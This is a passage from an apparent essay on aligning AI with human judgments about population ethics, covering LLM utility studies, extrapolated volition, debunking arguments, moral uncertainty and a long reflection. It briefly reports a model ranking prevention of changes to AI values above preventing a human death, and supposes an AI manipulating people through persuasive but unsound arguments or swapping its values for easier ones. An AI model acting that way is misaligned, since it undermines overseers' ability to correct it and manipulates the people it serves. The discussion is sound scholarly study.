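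But the shape of the curve may partly come from the method. A forced choice shows how reliably a model picks the larger number, just as a reward model's scores show how reliably people pick a response. If a model makes as many mistakes comparing 1 with 10 as comparing 1,000 with 10,000, the fitted curve will be logarithmic, even if the model counts every life equally apart from those mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this by showing that in larger models, the utility of a gamble was close to the average utility of its possible outcomes, which suggests that the utilities measure more than mistakes. However, their example gambles involve money and elections, so we can't assume the same is true of large numbers of lives.

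Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models discount money over delays of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's discount rate fell as the delay grew, as the public's did in the American telephone survey about saving lives. They take this kind of discounting as a sign that larger models put considerable weight on the future. But five years is very short compared with the futures discussed here.

The exchange rates also depend on the model's task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The overall ranking hardly changed, but the value of one outcome relative to another did. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio between their utilities across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing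 a school essay, its choices ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. With no context, they did so for none.

Comparing the largest and smallest of five ratios exaggerates the typical change, which was a factor of about 1.55 between two contexts. The figure of 2.47 also compares utilities, not numbers of lives, so it doesn't show how far the rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life would move. But rankings within the human-life category were among the least stable, which makes it harder to infer a fixed value of life from a model's answers. Even consistent answers may not predict behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices and correctly predicted 94 per cent of other choices of the same kind, but it reports a gap between these utilities and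 what the models do.

Models, like people, give very different answers when they rate several amounts together than when they rate each one alone. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose between 20p and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. When nine models rated each amount separately, the exponents relating ratings to amounts were between 0.01 and 0.37. Two of these models also rated all the amounts in one list, and their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. Winning 60 times as much money is rated only about twice as good with an exponent of 0.18, but about 49 times as good with an exponent of 0.95.

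Seeing the whole list may have helped the models spread their answers across the scale. Spreading them works for amounts up to £12, but on a proportional scale where 10¹⁸ lives rate 50, ten billion lives would rate 0.0000005. Marks and Vollberg also found that the models' choices between gambles mostly followed the average payoff, even though their separate ratings were so flat. A developer who used only the ratings would misjudge how these models choose.

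Alexander and Kling tested sensitivity to scope in a more practical setting by having six models advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at different tax levels. On the measure they had chosen for the test, the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, never valued cleaner water across the whole region less than in the local watershed inside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region less in five of eight comparisons.

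Newer models therefore make fewer obvious mistakes, but a model can pass this test while responding only slightly to scope. On a second measure, Terra's answers implied that a one-level improvement was worth $1,623 a year locally and $2,066 across the region to a household earning $75,000, an elasticity of only about 0.07. Sonnet 5's elasticity was about the same, although for two other improvements its estimates were slightly lower for the region than locally. Valuing the regional improvement only slightly more may be good advice for a household that mainly uses the water near home, so these results don't show how the models would value distant lives.

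Researchers have begun to ask models more directly about the far future. *Story Imprinting* (2026), for example, asks them whether ethics must reach beyond what we can vividly picture. It classifies their replies as focused on the future or on the present, and warns that many replies call the question contested before taking a side. This method can show which way a model leans, but it would count a reply that favours 10¹⁶ future people the same as one that favours 10¹⁸.

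### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that AI should follow standards suited to its role in society, negotiated by the people affected. It rejects preferences as the foundation of alignment, whether the AI is meant to satisfy one person's preferences as fully as possible or the combined preferences of many. People can have antisocial preferences, change their minds, or act in ways that don't reveal what they want.

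*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels and partly construct them as they interact with others, so it isn't clear which ones an AI should follow. For instance, two similar surveys of Americans found opposite priorities on preventing extinction. Treating either average as a fixed fact about what Americans want would be strange.

The problem is worse for a system that influences who will exist. If its goal is to satisfy as many preferences as possible, it could create 10¹⁸ people who want what they already have. Counting only the preferences of people alive today would prevent this, but it would let about eight billion people decide for everyone who comes later. The system could also still influence what those eight billion want. As *Constructive Alignment* points out, satisfied preferences alone don't show whether a system respected people's choices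 or shaped them.

Public judgments can matter even if they are poor evidence about what is good. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that alignment requires principles that people widely consider fair, chosen through a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, rather than the discovery of the true moral theory. People who disagree with the result may still accept it if the process was fair. Similarly, if a town votes for a new library, its council has the right to build one, even if the money would have done more good elsewhere.

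This is a good reason to involve the public, but it doesn't justify every use of their answers. Huang and colleagues surveyed about a thousand American adults who already knew something about generative AI, so the result has little authority over anyone else. OpenAI worries that the automated steps in its own process may be too hard to interpret to seem legitimate. Future people can't take part, although they have the most at stake.

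People also need to know what they are agreeing to. Someone who says how much they would pay to prevent floods hasn't agreed that a future's value is its population to the power 0.22. If they learned that this formula can favour giving up ten billion certain lives for a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of no lives at all, they might well reject it. (Whether an AI should follow what people would approve if they were better informed is a separate question.) Developers who want the public's consent should therefore ask people about that gamble directly, instead of deriving an answer from a curve fitted to their answers to other questions.

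## Should an AI follow corrected or idealised judgments instead?

If people would reject a formula once they saw its implications, developers could try to work out what those people would accept instead and train an AI on that. The best-known proposal of this kind is much older than today's language models.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

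A powerful AI would apply this idea to everyone. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, including how they would influence each other along the way. It would then act where those wishes agree, though a strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent. Where the AI couldn't predict what humanity would decide, it would leave the options open. If its predictions were too uncertain overall, it would stop or call a programmer.

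The proposal works best for plain mistakes. Someone who believes that every life counts equally, but puts one million halfway between a thousand and a billion, would want to know about the error. Yudkowsky calls this kind of correction a short-distance extrapolation, because the person would readily agree once somebody explained it.

No hidden fact like the diamond's location settles whether extra lives add less value once 10¹⁶ people exist. People might change their minds about this only after long argument, and their present selves might not understand the result. Yudkowsky would trust selves this far removed from us more when they object to something than when they recommend it. Suppose they would probably place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. That would be a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with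 cheesecake.

This caution favours smaller populations. Suppose that, after extrapolation, half of humanity holds the total view and the other half thinks that lives beyond the first few trillion add almost nothing. Filling the galaxy with people would require broad agreement, so it would stay empty by default, and the first half would lose nearly everything it cares about. Yudkowsky also soon had doubts about these rules, because they could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to improve.

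### Too many ideal selves

Two copies of someone who is undecided about population ethics could end up disagreeing because they considered the same arguments in a different order. One starts with the mere addition paradox, accepts each step, and later dismisses the repugnance of the conclusion as a bias. The other starts with the Very Repugnant Conclusion, rejects the total view for implying it, and later assumes that the mere addition paradox must contain a mistake. Both eventually know all the same arguments and have all the facts right, but they still disagree, so an AI couldn't decide which of them to follow by gathering more information.

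In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) discusses the view that what a person ought to do depends on what an idealised version of them would want. Horne argues that each person has too many ideal selves, whose advice may conflict or be impossible to compare, but thinks the view can be rescued without appealing to values that hold whatever anyone wants.

Developers would still have to choose a procedure for correcting people's judgments. If they relied on people's present preferences to choose it, uninformed people would be deciding how their own judgments should be corrected. Relying on idealised preferences instead would require developers to have already decided how to idealise them. People's later approval would be weak evidence that the procedure was sound, because people brainwashed into accepting the total view would probably be glad of it too.

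Yudkowsky acknowledges that programmers choose the starting point, and that different reasonable starting points may or may not lead to the same stable result. If they all led to the same view of vast populations, the objection would be much weaker. I see little reason to expect this, because philosophers who know the same arguments still disagree.

The process could also damage the values it is supposed to clarify. A program that labels ordinary photographs correctly may confidently mislabel one with alterations a person would hardly notice. People form their values in everyday life, and those values may have similar weak points. An AI that searched for the most convincing arguments about 10¹⁸ lives might find ones that persuade people only because of these weak points.

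To see why, suppose that an argument's appeal is the sum of its soundness and an unrelated charm, which vary independently along bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and s. Charm then accounts, on average, for this share of the most appealing argument's lead over a typical one:

s² ÷ (1 + s²).

In areas where people judge well, s might be 1/3, and charm would account for a tenth of the lead. In a very unfamiliar area, s might be 3, and charm would account for nine-tenths. Searching a million arguments instead of ten would make the winning argument more convincing but wouldn't change these shares.

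Careful reasoning can protect people by exposing a trick, and it has worked in areas as far from everyday life as quantum physics. But physicists can also check their arguments with experiments, which nobody can do here.

### Distrusting judgments because of their origins

A less ambitious correction would keep most of people's judgments and discount those whose origins give reason to doubt them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate the idea with someone who believes baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that this belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief may still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection like the pill. If people value something only because valuing it helped their ancestors reproduce, they should be less confident that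 it is valuable.

These arguments are most convincing when they target only a few judgments. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolutionary explanations undermine the case for egoistic values but not for impartial concern for everyone. A similar argument could be made about the future. Ancestors who looked after their own children left more descendants than those who worried about distant generations, so we would expect people to feel little for distant generations whether or not they matter.

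But natural selection presumably also favoured people who wanted their families to continue, which makes our horror of extinction suspect too. An AI that dismissed our neglect of distant generations but kept our wish for descendants would become keener to fill the galaxy, and the reverse choice would make it less keen. Our dislike of pain also has an obvious evolutionary explanation, but hardly anyone would want an AI to stop caring about pain for that reason.

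Some philosophers argue that evolution undermines *all* our moral beliefs. A developer couldn't avoid this problem by telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, because choosing that instruction is also a moral judgment. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping debunking arguments the least plausible kind, but they worry that an AI could move too easily from good debunking arguments to bad ones. If it learned to give up a bias against other species because the bias comes from tribal instincts, it might also give up the belief that friends and family are important. It might also look for arguments for replacing its values with ones that are easier to satisfy.

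They conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little, as long as people can correct it later. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from many mistakes but must not adopt goals that would destroy that future. As a safeguard, they propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed.

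In Dale and Saad's toy example, the members are three versions of GPT-4, one utilitarian, one duty-based and one that follows common sense. They read invented evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad, then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against is enough to prevent it. If each member had an independent 10 per cent chance of voting wrongly, all three would do so once in a thousand votes. If they shared a blind spot because they came from the same model, it could happen as often as once in ten. Dale and Saad suggest varying the members' design and training data as well as their instructions, which should help. They acknowledge that the approach also assumes doing nothing for a while is safe, which isn't true of an AI driving on a motorway.

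### Giving every theory some weight

Developers could admit that they don't know which population axiology is right and give weight to several, instead of deciding which judgments to trust. The simplest way to handle this uncertainty is to follow the most likely axiology, but Greaves and Ord point out that it may have only a 10 per cent chance of being right. Someone who follows it could then choose an option that they are 90 per cent sure is much worse.

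Greaves and Ord find it more plausible to maximise expected moral value, which means multiplying an option's value on each theory by the probability that the theory is right, then adding up the results. This accounts for both how likely each theory is and how much is at stake if it is right. However, it requires a common unit of value across theories, and neither the total view nor the average view specifies how to convert between their values.

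One solution is to put the theories on a common scale using a case where they agree. Suppose one extra point of welfare for everyone in a world of 1,000 people is worth 1,000 units on both views. We can then return to a choice from the population surveys, between 1,000 people at +100 and a larger world with n people at +50. On the average view, the smaller world is better by 50,000 units, however large n is. On the total view, the larger world is better by 50n − 100,000 units. The table shows the results for someone with 99 per cent confidence in the average view and 1 per cent in the total view.

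| People in the larger world | Total view: gain from choosing it × 0.01 | Average view: loss from choosing it × 0.99 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 49,000 | 49,500 | Smaller world, narrowly |
| 1 million | 499,000 | 49,500 | Larger world |
| 1 billion | about 500 million | 49,500 | Larger world |

If the larger world had 10¹⁸ people, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the total view is right would be enough to favour that world, so someone almost certain of the average view would have to act as though it were false.

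Greaves and Ord show that when we give weight to several theories, the total view outweighs many of its rivals in large populations. As populations grow, the stakes on the total view grow without limit, but the opposing stakes do not on the average view, on theories with a ceiling, or on theories that count only present people. Some philosophers designed theories with a ceiling to resemble the total view when populations are small and the average view when they are large. Giving weight to both the total and average views has the opposite effect, because the total view outweighs the average view when populations are large.

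A theory that someone thinks unlikely could decide the choice with realistic numbers too. Greaves and Ord imagine everyone alive giving up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare to cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion people per century, the sacrifice is worth making even for someone who thinks the total view is only about a hundredth as likely as a theory that counts only present people. If humanity would go on to settle 100,000 planets, the total view would need to be only about a hundred-millionth as likely.

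The choice of unit can delay this result. If each unit on the average view counted a million times as much, the smaller world in the table would remain the better choice until the larger one had about 100 billion people. Greaves and Ord add that some ways of giving theories equal influence make it much harder for the total view to dominate, and that it's unclear whether it would do so in practice.

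The result also changes for someone who gives weight to critical-level views. With a 40 per cent credence in the total view and 10 per cent in a critical-level view with a threshold of +50, the two together act like a single theory with a threshold of +10. A galaxy full of people at +5 would then count heavily against settlement, although their lives are good.

Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with people who think all this refutes the method. A tiny credence that setting cats on fire is wonderful shouldn't decide what anyone does, however wonderful it would be. But they think an honest enquirer should have a credence of at least about 1 per cent in the total view and related critical-level views, which makes avoiding extinction more like insuring a house against an unlikely fire.

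I agree that 1 per cent is reasonable, but the method is an odd way to respect what people think about vast futures. With 10¹⁸ lives at stake, it could give the same answer whether 1 per cent or 90 per cent of people accepted the total view.

### Bargains between theories and between people

A moral parliament limits the influence of high stakes. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. If the total view had one seat in a hundred, its delegate couldn't dictate the result, but could offer to support the other delegates on every smaller question in return for their help with preventing extinction. (Dale and Saad propose a different kind of parliament, whose members are AIs and whose main purpose is to prevent rash action.) The result would depend on the voting rule and on which questions were decided together, and someone would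 also have to choose these.

Bargaining works best when the two sides want different amounts. Suppose two groups have a million star systems to divide. One values systems in proportion to how many it gets, while the other values n systems at n ÷ (n + 10), which rises quickly and then levels off. If they tossed a coin for everything, each would get about half of its maximum value on average. If the second group instead took 10,000 systems, or 1 per cent, and the first took the rest, the second would get 99.9 per cent of its maximum value and the first would get 99 per cent.

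This wouldn't help two groups who both wanted as many systems as possible, one to fill them with happy people and the other with works of art. It also wouldn't satisfy someone who wants nobody to suffer anywhere, because they care about what happens in the other 99 per cent. They might still accept if the first group promised to prevent suffering there, which might take relatively few of its resources. People who hold the average view would be harder to please. Ten billion people at +100 in their own region would barely affect the average if 10¹⁸ people lived at +50 elsewhere.

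Developers would also have to find out which group each person belongs to. Surveys would make most people seem easy to satisfy, since most people's answers barely change with the numbers. Some of them would be content with 1 per cent, but those who hadn't registered the numbers might later find they had given away nearly everything they cared about. People who knew how the developers would use the survey could also exaggerate how much they cared about scale to get a larger share.

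### Waiting, and who decides in the meantime

If we can't yet tell people's mistakes from their values, we could postpone the choices that depend on the difference. Supporters of a long reflection propose that humanity first make itself safe from extinction, then spend as long as it needs working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling the galaxy. People would do the thinking themselves, so nobody would have to trust an AI's prediction of what they would conclude.

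The loss from waiting looks enormous as a number of lives but tiny as a share of the total. Greaves and MacAskill's scenario of biological humans across the Milky Way contains 10³⁶ lives. If its end date is fixed, starting a thousand years later loses 10²⁶ of them. That is ten billion times as many as Bostrom's estimate for the Earth, but only a ten-billionth of the scenario's total.

Extinction during the wait is a much greater danger. A risk of 0.1 per cent per century adds up to about 1 per cent over a thousand years, which is an expected loss of 10³⁴ lives. If settling the galaxy sooner would remove that risk, the wait would have to improve the future by more than 1 per cent to be worthwhile on the total view. People alive now could lose more than their distant descendants if the wait also delayed new medicines, but postponing settlement doesn't require delaying medicine.

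As Greaves and Ord point out, inaction is also a choice, so we can't just wait until we are certain. In Geruso and Spears's low-fertility scenario, each generation would be about a fifth smaller than the last. After a thousand years, or about 33 generations, the population would be less than a thousandth of its present size. People who wanted to keep the option of a large future open would have to act long before they agreed on whether a large future was desirable.

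Somebody would also have to enforce the wait. A single group that launched ships to other stars could end it for everyone, because the ships might be impossible to catch. Preventing this could require a worldwide authority that lasted for centuries and might itself be very hard to remove. And anyone with a persuasive AI would have a strong reason to influence what the rest of humanity concluded. So a long reflection would need agreement at the start about who may use force and what counts as fair persuasion, even if it left population ethics until later.

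### If ants had tried to align humans

All these methods assume that we can describe the options well enough to judge them, at least after more thought. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* questions this by imagining that ants had somehow made humans serve them. Seven short memoirs by these humans describe different ways this could go.

In the first scenario, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They never study disease, so they can't help when many ants start dying. In the second, humans are free to act as they like and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside ant colonies. In later scenarios, humans understand disease, but some can only give the ants information, which the ants can't understand. Others can take only actions the ants would recognise,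 which rules out an antifungal drug.

The sixth group of humans treats the ant hill as sacred. It protects the ants from new diseases and plans to move the Earth to safety as the Sun changes, but never lets the ants leave the planet. The seventh group has a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, the council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly.

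The Council's method is much like Yudkowsky's. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since ants that could understand space travel would no longer be much like ants. The Council might decide to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would reflect its own opinion of what is good for ants more than what the ants wanted. Similarly, an AI that resolved all our disagreements in favour of the total view might be following its own philosophy instead of ours.

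Unlike ants, humans can learn new concepts when someone explains them. Conitzer considers the possibility that advanced AI won't be so far beyond us, in which case we could, with enough help, still contribute usefully to its decisions. But some of our concepts are already unclear when applied to vast futures. If the same digital mind runs on two computers at once and has identical experiences on both, it isn't obvious whether that counts as one life or two. Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² lives could be far too high if many were copies, and asking people to value 10⁵² lives wouldn't settle how to count them.

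Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligent AI really well might require solving every problem in philosophy. If there are moral facts that don't depend on us, such an AI might be more likely than we are to discover them. But we might not want it to act on them if they required letting humanity die out and filling the universe with lizards.

Our concepts may be better at excluding terrible futures than at choosing the best one. Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system. We don't need to work out Fred's views on population ethics to be confident that he still wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips. However, the anteater farms show that even a simple wish can go wrong when somebody turns it into a goal. The ants presumably wanted anteaters to stop eating them, but the humans learned to want the satisfaction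 of killing anteaters.
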